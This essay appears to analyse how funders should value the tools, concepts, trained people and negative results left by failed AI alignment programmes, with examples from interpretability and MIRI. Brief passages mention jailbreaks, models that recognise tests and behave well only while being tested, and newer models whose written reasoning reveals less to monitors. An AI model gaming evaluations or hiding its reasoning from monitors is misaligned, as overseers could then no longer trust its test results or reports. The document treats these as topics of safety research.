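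In a survey at the time, experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If a result lost 90% of its value over 25 years, its value would decay by about 9% a year. At that rate, research would keep 63% of its value over five years, so near-sightedness is a weaker reason to wait if advanced AI is close.

Ord's tenth, however, accounts for more than decay. It includes the chance of choosing the wrong approach, which the running example already counts by valuing the byproducts of an unsound idea at only 0.4 basis points. It also includes the chance that somebody else would have done the work, which is a question about marginal value. A funder who applied the tenth to the 0.68 would subtract some losses twice.

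Near-sightedness about future needs is less of a problem for general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed people, because they can be redirected. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, but warned that growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it collapse. Trained researchers with broad skills are closer to this kind of resource than specialised tools are.

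Ord also gives a reason, though less confidently, to start some specific research early. Some work has to happen in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. A concept from a failed programme could keep its value for a long time if later stages depend on it.

### Estimates from business and from MIRI

Economists have studied how quickly companies' research loses value, because national accounts treat it as an investment that wears out. Statisticians traditionally assumed a rate of 15% a year. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2020) estimated rates for major American high-tech industries from government data for 1987 to 2007, using a model of the profits companies expect from their research. The rates varied by industry and were generally above 15%.

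The running example's 20% is consistent with that finding, but profits are an imperfect guide to an alignment tool's usefulness. A discovery earns a company less once competitors copy it, but copying makes a safety tool more useful, so rates based on profits would be too high for alignment. On the other hand, AI methods probably change faster now than those in most industries did before 2007.

Research can also lose its value suddenly. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's theoretical work in 2016, there was a "strong consensus" that it was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning now underlies the leading AI systems, so that part of the condition has been met. The 20 years end in 2036.

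A yearly percentage describes this kind of risk poorly. Suppose a concept is worth 0.1 basis points if AI develops through deep learning and 1.0 if it develops another way. A funder who considers the two equally likely would value the concept at 0.55 basis points. If the probability of deep learning rises to 90%, the value falls to 0.19, even if only a few months have passed.

MIRI's early work on giving AI the right values has lasted better. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was writing about this problem in depth as early as 2001. Its description of the problem did not depend on how engineers would build AI, and it is still useful even though the methods have changed completely.

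### Errors that look like decay

Sometimes a result was never worth what people thought. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings. The paper recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

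If a programme leaves behind explanations that may contain mistakes, the funder should lower their starting value and leave their decay rate unchanged. Suppose the explanations' value fell from 1.0 to 0.5 basis points over three years. If the cause was decay, it would fall to about 0.25 over the next three, but if the cause was a mistake that researchers have now corrected, it may stay at 0.5.

### When old methods become useful again

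A byproduct that has lost its value can also regain it. A language model contains many neurons, simple units that each produce a number, and early interpretability researchers tried to work out what individual neurons did. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Much of the field therefore stopped studying neurons directly and built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts first.

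In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped produce. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs.

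On this account, neurons often look less coherent than they are because they acquire related uses during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata and colleagues had suggested this process in a 2021 paper, but people forgot the subsection that described it. A funder estimating that subsection's value in 2024 would probably have put it at zero.

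Goodfire and Anthropic have since published supporting results. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote at Goodfire, reports that turning off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In the same paper, AI agents wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or to random text. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

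The older approach already has some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, so newer tools are still better for that task.

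The revival is still contested, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a simple description, following that many at once would be difficult.

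The methods could also go out of date again. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by testingthewaters (2026) on the forum LessWrong, suggests that at least some of the work should apply to AI companies' private models, but perhaps only until the companies adopt a substantially different design.

A funder can include the chance of a revival in an estimate. If the running example's byproducts have decayed to 51.2% of their original value but have a 10% chance of recovering fully, their expected value is 51.2% + 10% × 48.8% = 56.1% of the original. This would raise the programme's estimate only from 2.35 to 2.38. Revivals matter more for concepts than for tools, because keeping an old idea available takes almost no work, while old software usually needs repairs before it runs on new models. Much of what made neurons worth studying again was also new, including the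 AI agents that wrote the descriptions.

### The cost of rebuilding a tool

The option of buying byproducts directly also limits the value of a tool that already exists, as long as somebody could build a replacement in time. If losing a tool would increase risk by 0.3 basis points but engineers could rebuild it for $1 million, the tool is worth only 0.15, the least that the funder expects $1 million to achieve elsewhere. Any harm during the wait for the replacement has to be added:

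value of the tool = the smaller of B and (C × m + W)

B is the loss if nobody replaces the tool, C is the cost of rebuilding it, m is the funder's minimum return, and W is the loss during the wait.

AI agents, which can write and test software with little supervision, have reduced C considerably. In 2026, GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in the programming language Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines and argues that a rewrite of that size would have been unaffordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separately submitted sets of changes, with automated tests and human review.

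*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Instead, a single developer did most of it. Headlines put the cost of the AI at $120,000, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

As a rough comparison, if a team has six engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, one or two years of their work would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. One engineer for 14.5 weeks costs about $84,000, for a total of about $204,000 including AI costs. For an alignment tool of this size, the replacement-cost cap would fall from 0.27–0.54 basis points to about 0.03, not counting any loss during the wait.

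The true saving is probably smaller, because the bill for AI is only part of the cost. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a good example. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in a language called Zig. In May 2026, he used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it in Rust, which took 11 days and $165,000 of AI use, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December (Bun, 2026), so it stood to benefit if the rewrite looked like a success.

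The new version does work. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files inside a copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests the rewritten Bun was already running on millions of devices by July. But Lockwood pointed out later that month that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, its longest gap since 2022. By mid-August there was still no release and more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting, according to Piirainen in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. A safety team that needs a dependable tool would also have to pay for this later work.

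Both projects also had a working program to copy. A team that loses an alignment tool has to reconstruct its design as well as its code, and a team that never had the tool may not know it is worth building. Easier programming therefore lowers the value of a tool's code much more than the value of the idea behind it.

Cheap rewriting also limits the damage from decay. Suppose a tool would be worth 0.3 basis points if it worked with current models, but after three years of decay it is worth only 0.15. If an update costs $200,000, or 0.03 basis points at the funder's minimum return, it is worth paying for, and the loss from decay is then 0.03 basis points instead of 0.15. Sumner writes that until very recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. Mistakes in a tool's original design may therefore also be less permanent than they were.

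The cap does not affect the running example's total. In the earlier comparison with separate projects, replacing the tool, concepts and researchers cost $5 million, equivalent to 0.75 basis points. The byproducts are now worth 0.35 basis points, so the cap would lower the total only if replacing all three cost less than about $2.3 million.

### What automated research does to each byproduct

AI that does research as well as programming would affect more than tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI tools for existential security*, advise preparing for the automation of safety work, which could make today's labour-intensive methods obsolete. The effect would differ between byproducts:

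| Byproduct | What makes it go out of date | Likely effect of automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | New models that it cannot handle | Cheaper to update, but also cheaper to replace |
| Concept | AI develops in a way that it does not fit | Easier to test, so useful old ideas may return sooner |
| Proof | Real systems no longer meet its assumptions | Cheaper to adapt to new assumptions, or to find again |
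| Benchmark | Models reach the top score or recognise the test | Models outgrow it sooner, but agents can write new questions |
| Trained researcher | Methods change faster than the person learns | Routine skills lose value, while supervising AI may gain it |

A correct proof stays correct, so how quickly it loses value depends on whether anyone still needs the theorem. A proof that a certain kind of AI system is safe has little direct use if companies build another kind. Automated research could help keep the proof useful by showing which of its assumptions are unnecessary. But if AI systems can prove the same theorem in an afternoon, already having the proof saves only that much time, and knowing which theorem to prove is the more valuable byproduct.

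The Center for AI Safety argues that benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, remain useful even if engineers change how they build AI. This is plausible because a benchmark tests what a system does rather than how it works inside. However, a test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is safer, and a test becomes misleading if models detect it and behave well only while taking it. The method for writing the questions may therefore remain useful after the questions are out of date.

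The rate is hardest to estimate for people, because they keep learning. A researcher's value could rise for years after a programme ends. If AI takes over running experiments and writing code, someone who learned only those tasks may have little to add, while someone who can choose good questions and notice a misleading result could direct many AI agents at once. A moonshot that trains people in judgement would then produce more lasting value than one that trains them to operate its software. But this is difficult for funders, because many junior researchers develop judgement by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

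When byproducts decay at such different rates, applying a single average rate underestimates their remaining value. Suppose half of the running example's 0.68 basis points came from people and decayed at 5% a year, while the other half came from tools and concepts and decayed at 40%. After three years, 0.29 of the first half and 0.07 of the second would remain, for a total of 0.36. Applying the average rate of 22.5% to everything would leave only 0.32. After ten years, the separate rates would leave 0.21, nearly all of it from people, while the average rate would leave 0.05.

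## What a failed programme teaches and what that is worth

The running example's estimate of 2.35 basis points still leaves out the value of learning that an approach does not work. Including it raises the estimate only slightly, because outsiders learn very little from most failures and funders do not always act on the rest.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the value of the best decision now. If a funder has to choose an action a, and could first see a result r, it is

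VOI = Σ P(r) × max E[V(a) | r] − max E[V(a)]

where each maximum is over the available actions, and the sum is over the possible results.

Suppose the running example's programme has just failed, and another funder has $12 million to spend on either the same approach or safer work. The safer work yields 0.05 basis points per million dollars, or 0.6 basis points in total. The same approach would yield 5 basis points if its main idea is sound and nothing otherwise. Of every 98 failed programmes, 18 had a sound idea but didn't finish developing it, and 80 had an unsound idea. Suppose also that 40 of those 80 produce decisive evidence against the idea.

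A funder who has not read the results should continue with the approach, because its expected value is 18/98 × 5 = 0.92 basis points, compared with 0.6 for safer work. A funder who reads them first will switch to safer work in 40 of 98 cases, and gain 0.6 each time instead of nothing. This raises the expected value of the best decision from 0.92 to 1.16, so the results are worth 0.24 basis points.

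A negative result has value only if it is informative, public and able to change a decision. A result is uninformative if it is equally likely whether the idea is sound or not. A company can use a private result to redirect its own staff, but other funders will keep paying for the same mistake. And if the approach would yield only 1.5 basis points even if the idea were sound, the funder would choose the safer work whatever the results were, so the results have no value to the funder. The energy committee similarly assigned value to information only where it had affected a decision.

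### Why failure alone teaches little

In the running example, the idea is sound with a probability of 20%, and a sound idea succeeds 10% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the idea is sound after the programme fails is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.98 = 18.4%

The failure barely changes the funder's opinion, because even a sound idea would have failed nine times out of ten. Ten independent failures would lower the probability that the idea is sound only to 8%, and at $20 million each they would cost $200 million.

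Decisive evidence is far more useful. If half of the unsound programmes produce it and no sound programme does, finding it lowers the probability to zero. Not finding it has the opposite effect:

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40) = 31%

A programme that fails without finding a fatal flaw should therefore make the funder more optimistic about the idea than before it started. This can also change the funder's decision. Suppose a sound idea would yield 3 basis points for the other funder's $12 million. If the funder knows only that the programme failed, the approach is worth 0.55, slightly less than the safer work. On learning that the researchers found no fatal flaw, the funder should value the approach at 0.93 and go back to it.

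This reasoning works only if the researchers ran a test that an unsound idea could have failed, and would have published the result. If they never ran one, we learn nothing from the absence of evidence, and the probability stays at 18.4%. A funder can make a moonshot's failure more valuable by asking, before the work starts, which result would persuade the researchers to stop, and by paying early for a test that could produce that result.

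### The last correction to the running example

Decisive evidence arrives with a probability of 40%, because the idea is unsound in 80% of cases and half of those produce it. Suppose that other funders act on it half the time, and then move $12 million to work that yields 0.05 basis points per million dollars. The evidence adds

40% × 50% × 12 × 0.05 = 0.12

This brings the estimate to 2.47 basis points, still below the minimum of 3.0. The whole yield counts as a gain because the money would have achieved nothing if funders had spent it on an unsound idea. The 0.12 covers only other funders' money, because the value of the programme's byproducts already includes the later work of its own researchers.

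The result depends on how well other funders respond, and on how good their alternatives are:

| How often funders act on the evidence | New work yields 0.05 per $1 million | New work yields 0.15 per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 2.47 | 2.71 |
| Always | 2.59 | 3.07 |

In the most favourable case, the programme meets its minimum, but the table's figures are correct only if nobody else would have found the same evidence. If another laboratory would have published it a year later, the programme saves only the money that funders would have wasted in that year. With the $12 million spread evenly over three years, the 0.12 would fall to 0.04.

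### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test in 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to be valuable, they should already help with some task people cared about, and they chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

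The team compared two kinds of classifier on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The first, a simple one called a linear probe, could use all of the model's internal activity at a chosen point. The second could use only a few of the parts that a sparse autoencoder had split that activity into. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

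The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the main test. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the main test. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request.

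The linear probe was nearly perfect. On a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one, it scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The sparse autoencoders did worse:

- A classifier that used a single part could not even fit the training data.
- With about 20 parts, a classifier fitted the training data and handled familiar kinds of prompt, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
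- Extra training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an original autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The tools did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which meant a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

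Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to make them change direction. They could not tell whether the autoencoders were badly trained or whether the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few concepts. Better training might fix only the first problem.

Other studies strengthened the case. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reports that promising results repeatedly fooled them, then disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoided the problem of the missing list by using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered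 only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This is firmer evidence of a flaw in the tools, if real models resemble the artificial data.

Several groups were working on the question at once, so the field would probably have learned much the same thing without Google DeepMind. That lowers the marginal value of the team's result, but not to zero, because one negative result might be due to a badly chosen task and several are harder to dismiss.

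The team could have learned sooner that the approach was failing. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in the six months after the Anthropic paper that made the approach popular, the team learned little about whether it would work. Researchers were measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but nobody knew how accurate was enough, so no score could have shown that the approach was failing. The team doubts that it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks.

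The main effect was on what researchers worked on next. Google DeepMind's team gave up most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders and planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models. The post had eight authors. If each cost $500,000 a year, and the evidence led all of them to switch a year earlier than they otherwise would have, it redirected $4 million of work, a third of the amount in the running example.

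Elsewhere the response was weaker. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, did not give up on interpretability either. He told Wiblin in an interview that his view of the field had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### A dispute about what the test showed

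Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even an autoencoder that divided a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few concepts. He saw its failure as a reason to expect less from interpretability on tasks of this kind, rather than from sparse autoencoders in particular. In his view, a fairer test would have let people choose which concepts the classifier could use, based on their understanding of those concepts.

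Nanda replied that the change of direction rested on more than one experiment. Several practical tasks had failed, researchers had found many flaws in the tools, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. If the tools were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should have been easier. Marks accepted much of this, and agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should update a lot. Marks had never expected one, so the same evidence changed Marks's view less than Nanda's.

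They also disagreed about where interpretability's value lies. Marks attributed only about 35% of it to discovering unexpected problems, which is what sparse autoencoders seem to do best. Marks thought more of it would come from correcting a model's reasoning when nobody has data that separates the good reasoning from the bad. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had stopped a classifier from relying on people's gender without using any data labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made the success less impressive.

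The dispute affects what a funder should pay for. If sparse autoencoders are the problem, the funder could pay for another interpretability tool. If Marks is right, a different tool might fail in the same way, and the money should go to tasks where ordinary classifiers cannot work.

### MIRI's verdicts on its own research

In 2017, MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to align than those built with ordinary machine learning. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work.

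That was an unusually frank admission, but Soares did not know what had gone wrong. The team might have done the research badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Only a flaw in the theory would mean that nobody else should try it. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and some of the staff kept trying to rescue the project. The failure seems not to have produced decisive evidence, and a failure of that kind should do little to lower a funder's opinion of an idea.

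Soares also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. This was a good reason for MIRI to move its staff even if the theory was correct. It would be a weaker reason for a funder who expected AI to arrive later, or who could pay for a much larger team.

Outsiders learned less than MIRI did. They could read the verdict but not most of the research behind it, so they could not tell which ideas to avoid. The verdict covered only the research directions MIRI started in 2017, not its older Agent Foundations work. MIRI was still publishing theoretical research, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. A funder who took the verdict as evidence against all of MIRI's theory would have been judging that work by the failure of a different programme.

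The evidence of failure changed how MIRI used its money more than how much it received. Some staff left and others began new experiments, but its budget stayed about the same. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy had already awarded its two-year grant, and the post that announced the failure also announced another $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

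MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) later announced that public communication and policy had become the institute's top priority, although it still supported some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. No single experiment could have confirmed this judgement, because it concerned the whole field and its deadline.

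MIRI was willing to act on its own conclusions, and wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it should drop any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. But its funders had supported different work, and at the end of that year MIRI (2024) did not know how many of those who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund communication and policy. An organisation that changes direction can therefore lose funding that a new programme would have to replace, which reduces the gain from acting on the evidence.

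### Anthropic's change of priorities

According to Lindsey's update of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team has had difficulty giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical. In one method, called natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trains Claude to turn this activity into readable sentences. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

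The need for monitors had also grown, because the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less of what they are doing. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. This would make monitors more urgent even if neural networks could be completely understood.

The change of priorities is therefore weak evidence that the original goal is out of reach. Suppose a funder gives that goal a 20% chance of being achievable. If it is achievable, the team would still have changed its priorities 60% of the time, because of the urgent work. If it is not, the team would have changed them 90% of the time. On hearing the news, the funder should lower the chance to

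(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 14%

A funder could learn more from the difficulties Anthropic's researchers encountered than from the decision, but only if the researchers describe those difficulties in enough detail for others to judge whether they are permanent.

The redirected effort stayed within the same company and drew on skills already counted as a byproduct of the earlier research. A funder should not also credit the earlier programme's failure with everything the team now achieves, especially since Anthropic would have needed monitors anyway.

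### Approaches that researchers may have abandoned too early

Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious interpretability is still viable. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets an engineer watch software run step by step instead of guessing at the fault from a few printed messages.

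Gao also points to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of connected components that produce the behaviour together. The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because they trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

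Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding. A test that every method fails cannot show which approach to abandon. Gao proposes using weaker measures for now and gradually making them stricter.

One commenter replied that full human understanding is impossible because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one narrow question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates the answer. The commenter added that if researchers settle for less than proof, it is unclear how their work differs from the pragmatic kind. The two disagree much less about what to fund than about the goal. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted the field to keep them, partly because they seem more likely to work on future systems that are very different from today's.

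Cammarata's claim that researchers stopped studying individual neurons because they misread the evidence raises a more serious problem, since a negative result can be wrong. The running example assumes that decisive evidence never appears against a sound idea. Suppose instead that such misleading evidence appears in a tenth of the cases where a sound idea is left unfinished, which is 1.8% of all cases. Funders act on it half the time and lose the 5 basis points that their $12 million would have achieved, in return for 0.6 from safer work. The expected loss is

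1.8% × 50% × 4.4 = 0.04

This would reduce the 0.12 for information to 0.08. If misleading evidence appeared in about 30% of those cases, it would cancel the whole benefit.

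## What published AI safety estimates count

Corrections for overlap, failure, decay and information have lowered the estimate in the running example from the supporters' 4.0 basis points to 2.47. Few published estimates of AI safety work need all of these corrections, because most leave out tools and concepts. They also tend to value something other than a moonshot, such as an extra researcher, a training course or a grantmaking fund. Trained people, the largest byproduct in the running example, are the main product in many of these estimates.

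### One more researcher

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey published an interactive tool for estimating the chance that one extra AI safety researcher would avert an existential catastrophe. People who use it supply four guesses, which combine roughly as

chance of averting a catastrophe = R × f × m / N

R is the existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do anyway. N is the number of safety researchers when such systems arrive, and f is the share of the bad scenarios that doubling the safety work would avert. The multiplier m is the number of researchers the field eventually gains when one person joins today. It is 1 if the newcomer has no effect on anyone else, and higher if they attract others. If R is 10%, f is 5%, m is 2 and N is 1,000, the chance is 1 in 100,000, or 0.1 basis points.

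Cotton-Barratt and Dewey suggested comparing the answer with 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence humanity has over its future, so someone with a much smaller chance than that could probably use their share better elsewhere. Almost any plausible set of guesses passes this test, so the test cannot be used to rank research programmes. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected the answer to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude, which is far too rough to show whether a programme's tools add a quarter to its value.

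The tool assumes that a researcher either averts the catastrophe or does not, and the only byproduct it counts is the people in m. One reader objected that early work is worth more per person than late work, because some research has to happen in sequence. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. The tool also leaves out how early research affects a field's direction, which is much of what the running example's supporters hoped their concepts would achieve.

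### From a student project to a journal

In 2017, the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of students looking for the most effective charity to support, built a model of donations to MIRI. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's four steps, which estimate the value of the far future, the probability that AI causes human extinction, the reduction in that risk from one more researcher, and the researcher's cost.

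None of these steps depends on what MIRI was researching, so a donation to any other organisation that hired researchers at the same price would get the same estimate. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had spent months in 2016 examining MIRI's papers and its influence on the field, though it never quantified either.

Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the model to compare AI safety with resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption. They used probability distributions for the inputs, but the averages are enough to follow the calculation.

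They estimated the risk from AI in two ways. A 16% total existential risk over the next century, with 26% of it due to AI, gives about 4.2%. A direct estimate gave 8%. They gave the first method two-thirds of the weight because it forces people to think through more steps, and the weighted average is about 5.4%. The rest of the calculation concerns one additional researcher:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
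|---|---|---|
| Share of bad scenarios averted by the average extra researcher | 3% / 500 | 0.006% |
| Share averted by the first extra researcher | × 1.4 | 0.0084% |
| Including the people that researcher draws in | × 2.3 | 0.0193% |
| Reduction in existential risk | × 5.4% | 0.104 basis points |
| Reduction per $1 million, at $6 million for a career | / 6 | 0.017 basis points |

The 500 is the expected number of safety researchers when risky systems arrive, and the 3% is the share of bad scenarios that another 500 would avert. The factor of 1.4 reflects diminishing returns. If every doubling of the field is worth the same, the first of the 500 newcomers is worth 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the average, and the last is worth about 0.72 times the average.

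Using the full distributions, Denkenberger and colleagues found that a dollar spent on AI safety would preserve between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's long-term potential, or between 0.0002 and 0.1 basis points per million dollars. The estimate calculated from averages falls within this 500-fold range.

### Who pays the extra researchers

The multiplier of 2.3 more than doubles the estimate. It means that each person who joins the field today adds 2.3 people to the eventual community, including themselves. The model includes the research of all 2.3 people but the cost of only one career. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that the others would also need to be paid, and that their estimate could therefore be too favourable to AI safety.

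If everybody costs the same, the multiplier cancels. Let v be the value of one researcher and c the cost:

(m × v) / (m × c) = v / c

In the example, 2.3 careers cost $13.8 million instead of $6 million. The reduction in risk per million dollars falls from 0.017 to 0.0076 basis points, the same as without a multiplier.

Having other funders pay for the extra 1.3 researchers does not necessarily help, because the $7.8 million they would spend might have reduced risk at the same rate elsewhere. In that case, GiveWell's method of subtracting the value of the money's alternative use removes 0.059 of the 0.104 basis points, leaving 0.045, the value of the first researcher alone.

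Part of the multiplier remains if the other funders had nothing as good to spend their money on. If that money would have done only half as much good elsewhere, the amount to subtract is 0.029 basis points, which leaves 0.075, or 1.65 times the value of one researcher. A multiplier is therefore most defensible when a field has plenty of money and too few people worth hiring. Anyone who uses one should say where the salaries will come from and what the people hired would otherwise have done.

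A multiplier can also count the same work twice across researchers. If 217 early researchers each get credit for 2.3 people, together they get credit for almost the entire eventual community of 500. Crediting the other 283 for their own work would then count that work again.

Removing the multiplier would strengthen the main conclusion of Denkenberger and colleagues, who are associated with research on resilient foods. In the survey-based version of their model, even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on foods is 6 times as cost-effective as AI safety. Without the multiplier, it would be about 14 times.

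They treated decay differently in the two halves of the comparison. Preparations for resilient foods stay effective for 20 years on average in the survey version, while AI safety research has no expiry date. They explained that money for AI safety buys an entire career, which stays relevant for longer. That is reasonable for a person who keeps learning, but not for a tool they wrote in their first year. They also subtracted an average of 4% from the value of foods in a nuclear war, because a backup plan might encourage countries to keep larger arsenals, but made no similar deduction for AI safety. They mentioned information only as a reason to spend some money now, to find out whether more is justified.

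The inputs are now out of date. Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, whereas Coefficient Giving alone spent $400 million in 2025. By one count, the field had about 600 technical and 500 other staff in September 2025. Replacing an input of 500 people with this total of 1,100 would cut each newcomer's share of the work by more than half.

### When the multiplier decides the answer

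Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, has compared spending on alignment in general with spending on making an aligned AI treat animals well. In his model, each problem has an unknown cost and stays unsolved until spending reaches that amount. For alignment in general, the model puts the cost probably between $1 billion and $1 trillion and gives a 12% chance of a solution.

Dickens gave work aimed at animals, the newer field, a multiplier of between 1 and 10 because a dollar spent there might attract others. General alignment work got no multiplier because it is already well known. With the multiplier, the work aimed at animals is 2.7 times as good for animal welfare as general alignment work. Without it, general alignment work is 1.5 times as good. A guess about other people's future spending therefore changes the ratio by a factor of four and reverses the ranking. Dickens points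 this out and treats the choice as a close call.

Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, raised a different objection, that simple estimates do not give more weight to more robust evidence. The model therefore starts from a prior and lets strong evidence move it further than weak evidence, much as Karnofsky's formula does.

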